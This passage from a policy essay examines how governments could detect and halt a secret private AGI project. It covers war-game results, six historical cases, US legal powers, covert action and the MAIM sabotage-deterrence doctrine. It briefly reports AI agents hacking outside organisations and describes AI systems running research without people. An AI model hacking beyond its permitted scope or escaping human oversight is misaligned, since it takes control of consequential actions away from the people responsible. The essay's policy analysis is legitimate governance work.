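| Clear duties for each agency | Partly settled for hacking |
| International coordination | A US–China dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |

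The government has made the most progress on hacking, which officials already understood as a threat. Amazon's warning about Fable 5 reached people who could act on it, so escalation can work when the danger is familiar. The gaps that matter most in the runaway research scenario are still largely open. One has widened because the government dropped the 2023 reporting rules, which the study had counted as a useful first step.

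The study identifies where a response could fail but cannot show how often it would fail. Its recommendations also depend on people being frank. An employee who believes in the company's mission, or owns a lot of its shares, may not tell a government interviewer that the research is out of control.

### What players did in Intelligence Rising

Wasil and colleagues decided what everyone in their scenario would do, whereas in Intelligence Rising, a role-playing game, the players decide. Teams play the American and Chinese governments and companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn covers about two years, and players can act publicly or in secret. Dice settle uncertain outcomes. The game leads up to what its designers call radically transformative AI, which is roughly AGI.

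*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reviews 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. In most of them, companies advanced faster than governments could respond. Some government players were still working on misinformation and autonomous weapons while companies automated jobs on a large scale or pursued the most advanced AI. Governments that took strong action early sometimes turned to other issues afterward. Players representing the United States were often busy with elections.

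Governments often tried to take control of companies near the end of the game. This was easier for the Chinese teams than for the American ones, which usually settled for a partnership that often left the company to decide whether to deploy the final system. American companies also acted without their government's knowledge much more often than Chinese companies did.

No team delayed deploying the most advanced AI because of immediate safety concerns, although the facilitator offered the choice in almost every game. Some groups agreed to pause at an earlier stage, and those games tended to end better.

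Players frequently objected to the idea that a single company could become rich enough to dominate everyone else. Gruetzemacher and colleagues think this may reflect either a sound understanding of markets or a failure of imagination, since the East India Company had enormous power in the 1700s. Most of these players knew more about AI than the general public, and the game was designed to explore such possibilities, so busy officials may find the idea even harder to accept.

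The games are weak evidence about what real governments would do. The designers wrote the rules so that companies would race ahead unless governments took the initiative, which partly explains why companies usually raced ahead. The three facilitators helped design the game, ran it and co-wrote the study. They filled in record forms for only 17 of the 43 games. Many players came from groups already interested in AI risk. Two-year turns also make it hard to represent a fast response, such as Washington's model reviews of 2026, which took about two months to set up.

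TIME watched 12 players, including former officials, play a session of the game in Paris. The game ended with an AI wiping out humanity in 2027. The magazine noted that the rules assume very powerful AI will arrive within a few years and will probably be dangerous, so an ending like this is little evidence of the real risk.

The players' refusal to delay is more interesting because the rules allowed a delay. But the players had nothing to lose, since the world they were risking was imaginary. OpenAI had more at stake when it paused its training in September 2026.

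### Six cases

The table shows what governments did in past cases when the stakes were real. A state "knew" once its officials had specific evidence, and "acted" when it took its first substantial official step in response. Some of the starting dates are approximate.

| Case | Work began | State knew | State acted | Lag | What was left to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union and the Manhattan Project | 1940, in Britain | October 1941 | September 1942: orders uranium research | 11 months | Nothing within its reach |
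| Britain, America and Biopreparat | 1974 | October 1989 | May 1990: protest to Moscow | 7 months | A programme with tens of thousands of staff |
| Japan and Aum Shinrikyo's sarin | 1993 | November 1994 | March 1995: police raids | 4 months | The cult's leaders and remaining chemicals |
| China and He Jiankui's gene-edited babies | 2017 | November 2018 | November 2018: investigation and halt | Under a week | Further pregnancies |
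| United States and Facebook's Libra | 2018 | June 2019 | July 2019: lawmakers ask for a halt | 2 weeks | The whole project |
| United States and academic cryptography | 1975 | November 1976 | April 1978: secrecy orders | 17 months | Some products, but not the ideas |

The last four cases involve private actors, if university researchers working on their own initiative count as private. The Manhattan Project and Biopreparat were state programs.

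**The Manhattan Project.** Moscow received an early and detailed warning. According to Readly's *The soviet union had invented the atomic bomb first?* (2024), a spy sent it the MAUD report, a secret British study of whether uranium could make a bomb, at almost the same time President Roosevelt was briefed on it. History Today's *Radioactive Leak* explains that Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the secret police, feared the report was a British and American trick to lure the Soviet Union into expensive and useless research. German armies were also approaching Moscow at the time, so Stalin had more urgent problems.

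More spy reports weakened Beria's doubts. The State Committee of Defence's *On the Organization of Work on Uranium* (1942) then ordered scientists to resume nuclear research and report by April 1943 on whether a bomb was possible. The Soviet government had already had a British answer to that question for almost a year. Even then, the Nuclear Museum says, the wartime programme had only about twenty physicists. The full effort began in August 1945, after Hiroshima.

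An American official who suspects that an AI company is exaggerating to impress investors is in a position similar to Beria's. But Moscow could only build its own bomb, not stop an American project, while the US government has legal authority and police where its AI companies work. The Soviet Union also survived its delay. Its first test came 49 months after the first American one, according to The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project* (2019), and the United States did not use its monopoly to prevent that test. A decisive lead in AI, however, would leave no chance to catch up.

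The Soviet organisation Biopreparat developed biological weapons while posing as a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. The West had reason to suspect a secret programme long before it knew the details. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and some Western scientists thought this plausible for years. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the work.

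Britain and America protested privately about the Soviet biological weapons programme in May 1990, partly because they did not want to weaken the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. President Boris Yeltsin ordered an end to the Russian programme in 1992, after the Soviet Union collapsed. As with an AI data centre, outsiders could see the buildings but not what the work inside was for, which they learned from an employee. The case differs from AGI in that a 1972 treaty banned biological weapons, while no treaty bans AGI. Western governments also had no police powers in Leningrad, whereas they do have them over companies in their own countries.

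The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had made its first sarin, a nerve gas, by late 1993, and used it in the city of Matsumoto in June 1994, killing eight people. The police at first wrongly suspected a local man. That November they found traces of sarin by-products in soil near the cult's compound, but they hesitated to act, partly because Aum had legal status as a religious organisation.

A newspaper reported the soil results on 1 January 1995. The publicity led the cult to dismantle its production equipment and destroy most of its sarin before any police raid. In March, expecting a raid, members hurriedly made a new, impure batch and released it on the Tokyo subway. At least 13 people died and thousands were injured. The police raided the compound two days later.

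Japanese officials had strong evidence against Aum, a private group, and ample force to stop it, but they still acted too late. The raid they were planning also helped provoke Aum's attack, a risk when threatening any group that can strike first. Unlike Aum, an AI company has customers, shareholders and a lot to lose. It may also have broken no law, which would make its government even more hesitant.

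He Jiankui, a biologist on leave from a university in Shenzhen, edited the genes of human embryos to try to make the resulting children resistant to HIV. The world learned of his work from journalists on 25 November 2018. By then, twin girls had been born and another woman was pregnant. Chinese authorities ordered an investigation the next day and a halt to the work within the week, and a court later sentenced him to three years in prison.

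Several American scientists knew of He Jiankui's plans, and at least one heard of the first pregnancy in April 2018. Some told him they disapproved, but there is no public evidence that anyone warned the Chinese authorities. Experts who recognise a danger may see themselves as advisers or colleagues and not think it is their job to report it. China already had guidelines against implanting edited embryos, so officials did not have to decide whether they objected. The analogy with AI fails on scale, because the harm was limited to a few children and could not grow on its own after the state stepped in.

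Facebook announced Libra, a global digital currency, on 18 June 2019. The French finance minister objected the same day, and leading House Democrats formally asked the company to halt the project two weeks later. In October two senators warned Visa, Mastercard and the payments company Stripe that they could face closer scrutiny if they took part, and all three withdrew within days. The project changed its name to Diem, never launched a currency, and sold its assets in January 2022.

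This case is the best evidence among the six that a state can stop a powerful company in time, mostly without new laws. But Facebook had announced its plan long before launch and promised to wait for regulators' approval. It also needed partners that the government could frighten. Finance ministries and central banks understood the threat immediately because issuing money is their own job. A company that uses a model for its own research doesn't need a launch or many partners, and it doesn't compete with any ministry.

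**Cryptography.** In November 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for strangers to communicate secretly without first sharing a key. British intelligence had found the same idea years earlier and kept it secret, so at least one government understood its importance. In July 1977 an NSA employee wrote to warn a professional society that publishing such work might break export laws. The agency said he had acted on his own. In 1978 the US government imposed secrecy orders on two inventions, one by a university researcher, but lifted both within months after protests.

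Cryptography researchers kept publishing, although export controls slowed the spread of strong encryption products until about 2000. Anyone could copy the idea from a journal, and America's constitutional protection of speech made it hard to suppress. A frontier AI model, however, needs a data centre, which a government can find and switch off. Encryption is a closer comparison for published model weights and for research methods that let others build a strong model with fewer chips.

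In four of the six cases, the state took longer to find out than it then took to make its first move. The exceptions are cryptography, which the researchers published themselves, and Soviet uranium research, if its full effort counts as the first serious response. The AI company scenario assumed the reverse, with five months to find out and 13 to respond, so it may be too pessimistic about how quickly governments act once they have good evidence. But stopping a project can take longer than making a first move. Libra survived for 31 months after its announcement, and Biopreparat's work officially continued for about 30 months after Pasechnik defected.

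### What known cases leave out

The table can include only projects that somebody found out about, so it probably makes governments look better at noticing secret programmes than they are. Even the Soviet record stayed hidden for decades. *On the Origins of the Soviet Atomic Project* (1992), which drew on Russian intelligence archives, appeared half a century after the events it covers.

The six cases also exclude successes that were never made public. If officials persuaded a company to drop a dangerous plan, both sides may have had good reasons to say nothing, and leaving out such cases makes governments look less effective. Nobody knows which kind of missing case is more common, so the share of successes among these six is weak evidence of the chance of stopping a private AGI project.

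Historians also tend to look for ignored warnings after a disaster, and they usually find some. They seldom look for similar warnings that no disaster followed. In the earlier example, an employee's report was false about five times out of six. A historian who studied only the true reports would conclude that officials should always believe employees.

An article from the Hoover Institution argues that the discovery of Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, which many people remember as a triumph of American intelligence, was also an equally striking failure of warning. In September, American analysts had judged that Moscow was unlikely to put such missiles on the island, although the first of them had already arrived.

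## Legal powers to halt or take over a project

Officials who believe a warning still need a lawful way to act on it. No federal law bars an American company from handing over the work of research to an AI model, so the president would rely on powers that Congress created for other purposes, such as keeping weapons technology from enemies or getting tanks built on time. The table lists the main powers, from mildest to most severe.

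| Power | Who can use it | Legal test | Speed | Effect on a model for internal use only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | The president; the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Officials need the information for national defence or a consumer inquiry | Weeks, or months if the company resists | Officials learn about the work, but it continues |
| Export-control letter | Commerce Department | Foreigners would obtain controlled technology | Same day | Keeps the model from foreign staff |
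| Secrecy order | Patent office, on a defence agency's advice | Disclosing the invention would harm national security | Only after somebody applies for a patent | None; the company can go on using its invention |
| Defense Production Act order | The president | The order promotes the national defence | Days or weeks | Could take away the computing power it needs |
| Emergency economic order | The president | A foreign threat, and a foreign interest in the property | Same day | Little, unless foreigners have a stake in it |
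| Injunction | A judge, if a government or private party asks | A probable breach of the law, and harm that money can't repair | Hours to months | Could halt the work if some law forbids it |
| Seizure | The president, normally with authority from Congress | A statute that permits it, and compensation | Hours, once officials have their orders | Control of whatever they find |

### Demands for information

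Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, to help the president get weapons and supplies made. The act also lets the president demand records, take sworn testimony and inspect premises when he needs information to carry it out. President Biden used this power in a 2023 order to make companies report their training plans. A later president could issue a new order that also requires them to report how much of their research AI does, without waiting for Congress.

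The FTC, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, can separately demand documents from companies. On 14 October 2026 it reportedly sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents about safety incidents (Bot Mutiny, *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI*, 2026). These demands work much like subpoenas. A company can ask the FTC to narrow or withdraw one, and if the company still refuses to answer, the FTC must ask a judge to enforce it. Because these inquiries concern business practices, they suit a chatbot better than a model without customers.

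Answers alone would not stop a project, but officials would need them as evidence for almost any stronger measure.

### The export order of June 2026

The fastest power the US government has used against an AI company is the "is informed" letter. Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the Commerce Department can use one to tell a single company that it now needs a licence to export a particular item. The requirement applies at once, without the public consultation that normally precedes a new rule.

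Anthropic received such a letter about its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The company could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so within hours it withdrew both models from everyone (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). The letter also threatened criminal charges, according to PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026). Deliberate violations of the act carry up to 20 years in prison. The department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, 2026).

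The legal basis for the order was doubtful. American export rules treat the "release" of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that answering a customer's question does not release controlled technology, because the customer never sees the model's weights or source code. The Commerce Department had classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department also cited a regulation about military intelligence users in certain countries, such as Russia and China, but applied the order to foreigners from all countries.

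The department could reply that distillation lets a customer extract much of a model's ability from its answers. Harvard Law Review compares this with ordinary software, where an expert can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the compiled program. Even so, the rules on releases to foreigners inside the country exclude compiled programs.

Model weights fit the export rules better, since they are the technology itself. Rozenshtein points out that a control on weights would not affect customers but would keep the model from employees who are neither citizens nor permanent residents. That could disrupt a laboratory with many foreign researchers, including some who might be needed to fix the problem that worried the government. But an export order would have less effect as AI took over more of the research, because the company could carry on with its remaining staff.

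Officials would also have to decide which models to restrict. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, contrasts restricting a model only if it gives an adversary abilities that no other available model provides with restricting any model that has a dangerous ability. A secret model far ahead of its public rivals could meet both standards, but officials would have to test it to find out. Hoefer notes that the government has published no standard for which test results lead to which restrictions.

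### Secrecy, production and emergency powers

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, if a defence agency finds that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the patent office must order the patent application kept secret for a year, and the agency can renew the order. In 1978, such orders briefly stopped two cryptographic inventors from disclosing their work. A company can avoid an order by not applying for a patent. Even if it did apply, the order would stop it from publishing its method but not from using it, which might suit a company that wanted to keep the method from rivals.

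The Defense Production Act gives the president more leverage. He can make a company accept government contracts and fill them before its other orders, and he can allocate materials, services and facilities. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that a president might direct so much compute to a government project that nobody else could train a frontier model. Such an order could affect even a secret model, because it would apply to the chips the model needs.

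Hastings-Woodhouse says that a literal reading of the act appears to allow this, but that experts dispute whether it would work without support from Congress or the courts. One obstacle is that the president can control the general civilian market for a material only after finding that it is scarce and essential to national defence, and that the need can't be met another way without serious disruption.

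Presidents of both parties have stretched the act before. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an overview for the libertarian Cato Institute, says they have used it to subsidise favoured industries under an "ever-expanding definition of national defense". Companies rarely sue over a subsidy, but a company that lost its computing power would have a strong reason to, and judges might read the act more strictly than presidents have.

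The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 is a worse fit. A president who declares a national emergency can block transactions in property in which a foreign country or national has an interest, but the threat must come at least substantially from abroad. Officials could point to foreign spies or investors, though a judge might doubt that Congress meant to allow such an order against a whole American company because it has a few foreign shareholders. According to Harvard Law Review, the act also bars controls on "informational materials", a limit that the export-control statute lacks.

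### What a judge could stop

A court order can halt a company's work without any new action by the president or Congress. To get a temporary injunction from a federal judge, a plaintiff must show that it will probably win the case and would otherwise suffer harm that money could not repair. The judge also weighs the hardship to each side and the public interest. In an emergency, a judge can issue an order within hours, but an order issued before the company has had a hearing lasts at most 14 days unless the judge extends it. The main difficulty is finding a law that the company has broken or is about to break.

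On 12 November 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to stop them from developing advanced AI. Public Citizen, a consumer group and one of the plaintiffs, announced the suit in *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and also argue that the companies' work is a public nuisance. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint alleges five unlawful practices, including developing AGI and using AI to improve itself.

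According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the plaintiffs want the judge to bar more capable systems and to stop AI from autonomously conducting or directing research into them. Such an order would halt the project in the scenario even if the company never released anything.

Winning one will be hard. Private plaintiffs under this law must have lost money or property through the practice they challenge. The complaint quotes executives' warnings, including Dario Amodei's estimate of about a 25 per cent chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", but a general warning is weak evidence that a particular company is breaking the law now. A judge who granted the request would also have to decide what counts as more capable and find someone able to check. By mid-November no defendant had filed a response and no court had ruled.

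Florida's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in June over the safety of ChatGPT, has made a narrower request. On 28 September he asked a judge to stop the company from developing models without safeguards from a third party, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*. The request was still pending in mid-November. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing. But the pause began on 20 September, eight days before the request for an injunction, so that request cannot have caused it.

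Another lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to slow development. If it succeeds, companies may hesitate to agree on pauses unless a government orders them to or Congress exempts them from competition law.

### Seizure and its limits

The leading American case on seizing companies is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened the supply of weapons for the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that he had no power to do this. Congress had passed laws that allowed seizures under certain conditions, but Truman had not followed them. In 1947 Congress had also rejected a proposal to allow seizures in labour disputes of this kind.

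Lawyers still rely on Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion in the case. He reasoned that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the action, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when he acts against its will. An emergency seizure of an AI company might fall into the uncertain category. The company would argue that the seizure belonged in the weakest category, because the Defense Production Act once included a power to requisition property and Congress let that power lapse in 1953.

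Two older statutes might still let a president halt or take over a project. Under the Selective Service Act of 1948, he can take over a plant if its owner refuses to fill certain orders for the armed forces. The Communications Act of 1934, as amended during the Second World War, lets him close or take over facilities for wire communication during a war or threat of war. A judge would have to decide whether a data centre counts as a plant or a wire communication facility, and Congress was thinking of factories and telephone exchanges when it wrote these laws.

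The Supreme Court ruled against Truman's seizure of the steel mills 55 days after he ordered it, and the government controlled the mills for most of that time. In 55 days, officials could copy an AI company's files, question its staff and erase its machines. A judge might act faster today, but an unlawful seizure could still end a project before the company won in court, and could leave the government with a copy of the model.

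The Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes for public use, usually the market value. This doesn't have to delay a seizure, because the owner can sue for the money afterwards. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property for this purpose, so model weights and training methods probably can be too. Their value would be hard to settle, because the owners would claim they had been close to a historic breakthrough and the government would argue that nobody could lawfully have sold anything so dangerous.

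Stopping a project could cost the government less than taking it over. When a regulation limits how owners use their property, courts weigh the owners' losses and reasonable expectations against the government's purpose, and often award no compensation. The government also owes nothing for preventing a use that was already a nuisance under existing law.

A company might argue instead that its code is speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, challenged export rules that prevented him from publishing an encryption program, and a federal appeals court agreed in 1999 that the rules violated the First Amendment. The court later withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, but another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. Courts still let governments regulate what code does, as distinct from the ideas it expresses.

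The First Amendment case for protecting model weights is weaker than the case for protecting source code, because no person wrote the weights and people cannot read them as they read a program. A company that kept its model secret would also struggle to argue that the government had stopped it from publishing. The First Amendment has so far helped Anthropic in a different way, by protecting what the company said about the Pentagon.

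### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They then failed to agree on how the armed forces could use Claude, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted on excluding fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

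In February 2026 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum. It threatened to use the Defense Production Act, as *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* (Grantham-Philips, 2026) explains. It also threatened to declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. These threats were hard to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was essential to national defence and the second that Anthropic endangered it.

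Anthropic refused, and the Pentagon applied the label that month. It began removing Claude from its systems and barred contractors from using it for Pentagon work. Officials relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite rulings.

On 27 August a federal judge in California called one designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge found that the designation punished Anthropic for its public criticism and was not based on a credible threat (Law360, *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'*).

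On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation 2–1. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" to stop it from doing national security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). Frazier objects that the judges relied on a dictionary for key parts of the ruling, when Congress's own words described different threats (2026, *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*).

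On 13 October, Anthropic asked for a rehearing. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, thinks the full court will probably grant it, because the court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The appeals court ruled seven months after the dispute began, which is half of the 14 months a government would have in the fast case. Delay favors the side that already has what it wants, so slow courts help a government that can act first and defend itself later. A government that needs a judge's permission before acting might run out of time.

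The Pentagon never tried to stop Anthropic's research, and the company launched Fable 5 while the dispute continued. Anthropic could lose customers because of the label, but the label didn't apply to what the company did with its own models in its own data centres. The case is good evidence that a leading company will resist a powerful department, but much weaker evidence about what would happen if officials tried to halt its work.

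The quarrel could also make a real emergency harder to handle. When the export order arrived in June, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated it as proof that he had been right to drop Anthropic. If officials later had good reasons to act urgently against the company, its lawyers could cite remarks like this to argue that the government was taking revenge again.

### Control without ownership

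A government can control much of what a company does through contracts, security rules and official oversight while shareholders still own it, an arrangement called "soft nationalisation". Defence contractors already accept something similar when they do classified work. They must let government inspectors check their security, and they can lose the work if they fail. Some people expect quiet visits from security officials, which would be an informal version of this control.

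Washington has taken a few steps in this direction, including the secret review framework that Conner calls de facto licensing. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that the government must take responsibility for the security of frontier laboratories rather than leave it to the companies. If officials guarded a company's model weights, they would be well placed to learn how the company used them. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) says that the government currently relies on blunt tools such as emergency export controls and private pressure.

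Contracts give the government limited power because a company can refuse the terms, as the Anthropic dispute showed. The government also cannot threaten to cancel a contract with a laboratory that sells it nothing, such as Safe Superintelligence.

In a centralised state project, by contrast, researchers would report directly to the government. Hastings-Woodhouse doesn't take a position on whether such a project is a good idea, but describes how to make one safer. Both leaders and technical staff could trigger an emergency pause, and a board of experts with legal authority from Congress would have to approve new training runs.

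Urgent warnings would go directly to top government leaders, through a channel modelled on one that American agencies created in 1959 for critical intelligence. In its first year, that system cut the time such messages took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Routine reports would be due at regular intervals, whenever a model showed certain abilities, and whenever "effective compute" grew by a set amount. Effective compute counts better software as well as more chips, so an intelligence explosion would trigger reports even if it needed no new hardware. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute, and Anthropic's at every fourfold rise. In the fast case, with no additional chips, the first fourfold rise takes almost eight months, so a project using the fourfold threshold would be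 more than halfway through its 14 months before growth in effective compute triggered a report.

A government could also write the same reporting rule into a contract. A state project would let officials check the figures and order a halt without negotiating, but it would first require merging rival companies and persuading their staff to stay, which soft nationalisation avoids.

### China and the European Union

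China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services for the public and exempt companies that only develop or use the technology internally. The written law has the same gap as in the West, but Chinese officials depend less on finding the right statute. In November 2020 regulators halted the share listing of the financial company Ant Group two days before trading was due to begin, shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised them in a speech. Officials could probably halt an AI project just as quickly if they knew about it.

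The European Commission can demand documents about a general-purpose model, test it, and order its provider to restrict, withdraw or recall it. The EU's AI Office has sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that hacked outside organisations, though legal experts disagree about whether the AI Act applies. A recall order would do little about a model that was never on the market. The EU's treaties leave public ownership to its member states, so France could nationalise a French developer. No European government can seize an American one.

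### A proposed ban

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently outlaw superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill also proposes a "corporate death penalty", presumably the forced dissolution of the company, and would have the department supervise the destruction of any superintelligence.

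Their definition includes systems that match human abilities across a broad range of tasks, so it covers AGI as well as superintelligence. A prosecutor might argue that it also covers some models already on sale. A company could contest the definition in court as too vague.

The ban would still remove most of the legal obstacles to stopping a secret project, because it applies to development as well as release. A judge could issue an injunction against plainly illegal work, and a president who enforced the ban would be acting with Congress's authorization, the strongest position in Jackson's scheme. The threat of prison might also deter executives who would risk a $1 million fine. The department would have to monitor frontier systems at every stage.

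Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that employees at several leading AI companies support the bill, but that it is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. It had not become law by early December and will expire when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it passes first.

### Who would control the controllers

Some people who fear a company with superintelligence fear a government with it even more. A company that built superintelligence would still have to contend with the army and the police, which a president who seized it would already command. If AI could also replace soldiers and officials, the president would no longer need the cooperation of people who might refuse an unlawful order. The Pentagon dispute makes this worry more concrete, because the two uses Anthropic wanted to exclude are ones a would-be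 dictator would value.

Supporters of intervention reply that voters, judges and legislators can restrain a government, while a company that had gained a decisive advantage would answer to nobody. This argument holds only while those checks work. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan for a state project includes preparing for an internal power grab, but a president determined to misuse the project would probably start by replacing its board.

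The state could avoid some of this danger by halting a project without taking it over. Congress could authorize officials to shut down the machines and destroy the weights, and make it a crime for anyone, including a government agency, to run the model. Officials would be under great pressure to make an exception if they thought China was about to build something similar. Outsiders would also find it hard to confirm that no agency had kept a copy.

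## Covert action and control of chips, power and money

Seizing a company is public and risks a lawsuit. A government can also work in secret, by spying on a project or, if the project is abroad, by damaging it. Or it can cut off something the project needs, such as chips, electricity or money.

### Secret methods at home

The simplest secret method is for the government to ask a company to cooperate. From 1945 to 1975, three American telegraph companies gave the government copies of international telegrams without a warrant, under a programme called SHAMROCK. But in 2001 the telephone company Qwest reportedly refused to give the NSA its customers' call records because its lawyers thought this would be illegal. An AI company would find it harder to refuse on those grounds, because officials would be asking about its own research rather than its customers.

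Officials can also recruit an employee as an informant. The Supreme Court held in *Hoffa v. United States* (1966) that the Constitution does not protect a person who confides in someone who turns out to be an informant. Since 2008, FBI guidelines have let agents use informants in early inquiries without evidence of a crime, as long as the inquiry has an approved purpose such as national security.

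The employee takes a bigger legal risk than the agent. A 2016 federal law protects people who reveal trade secrets to an official in confidence, but only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law, so it might not cover the employee in the scenario. Still, an informant recruited before June could save enough time for the government to finish even in the fast case.

Wiretaps are harder to justify. A judge must find probable cause that somebody is committing one of a list of crimes or, in an intelligence case, that the target is a foreign power or its agent. An American company doing research with its own money meets neither test. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the president needs a warrant to wiretap domestic groups, even for national security. If a foreign spy worked inside the company, officials could get approval to wiretap the spy, but privacy rules would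 limit what they could keep about everybody else.

The US government would have almost no legal basis for secretly sabotaging an American company. Federal law defines covert action as an attempt to influence conditions abroad, so the president's power to approve it does not extend to a laboratory in San Francisco. In the nearest domestic precedent, a judge in 2021 let the FBI remove hackers' software from hundreds of private computers without telling the owners first. That precedent is narrow, because the agents were cleaning up after a crime and left the owners' own files alone.

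### Acting against a project abroad

A government has no police or courts in another country, but its own laws restrict it less there. An American president can order covert action abroad by approving it in writing and informing the intelligence committees of Congress. International law does not clearly forbid spying, though blowing up a foreign data centre would probably count as an illegal use of force.

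*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) includes a chapter by Karl Mueller of RAND on how states could attack AGI projects. A state could target data centres, chip factories, power supplies, the models or the people who build and fund them. It could use anything from subtle tampering to missiles, and most of these methods have precedents in campaigns against nuclear programmes. Mueller notes that some attacks would cost the attacker very little. These may be worth trying even if they will probably fail, and if nobody can tell who was responsible, the victim can't credibly threaten to retaliate.

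The Allied campaign against heavy water, a rare material that German nuclear research needed, shows how persistent a saboteur may have to be. In February 1943 Norwegian commandos wrecked equipment at Norsk Hydro's plant in occupied Norway. The plant was producing again within months. The Allies bombed it in November, and in February 1944 saboteurs sank a ferry that was carrying much of the remaining stock to Germany.

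China might prefer stealing from an American project to attacking it. Mueller suggests that its leaders could let the United States reach AGI first, then steal the results and try to put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that belonged to a private laboratory. Theft would deny the company a monopoly on the technology and create a second copy that the American government could not switch off.

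### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that the threat of sabotage could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, in which neither superpower dared to launch a nuclear attack because the other would have retaliated in kind.

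Like Katzke and Futerman, they expect a state that sees a rival approaching superintelligence to fear both domination and a loss of control. That state therefore has a strong motive to disable the rival's project, and large data centres are hard to protect. A rival that expects such an attack has less reason to start.

The threatened state would escalate gradually, which gives its rival chances to back down:

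1. It spies on the project.
2. It secretly interferes with the training of models.
3. It attacks the project's computers openly.
4. It attacks data centres physically.
5. It attacks targets that have nothing to do with AI.

A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, while a state practising MAIM would strike before its rival had finished building its AI. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, points out that such a state needs neither weapons that can survive a first strike nor certainty about who attacked whom. The state only has to make its rival expect the AI project to fail.

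This is stable only if each side can see and damage the other's projects, and both know roughly what would provoke an attack. Hendrycks and his co-authors propose a red line at "intelligence recursion", in which many AI systems do AI research without people. They also want states to hold talks, allow inspections, and keep data centres unfortified and away from cities.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet at the same time. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, note that a project's security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing its models, yet weak enough for rival states to observe and sabotage the project. A company that improved its security against criminals might therefore alarm the Chinese government.

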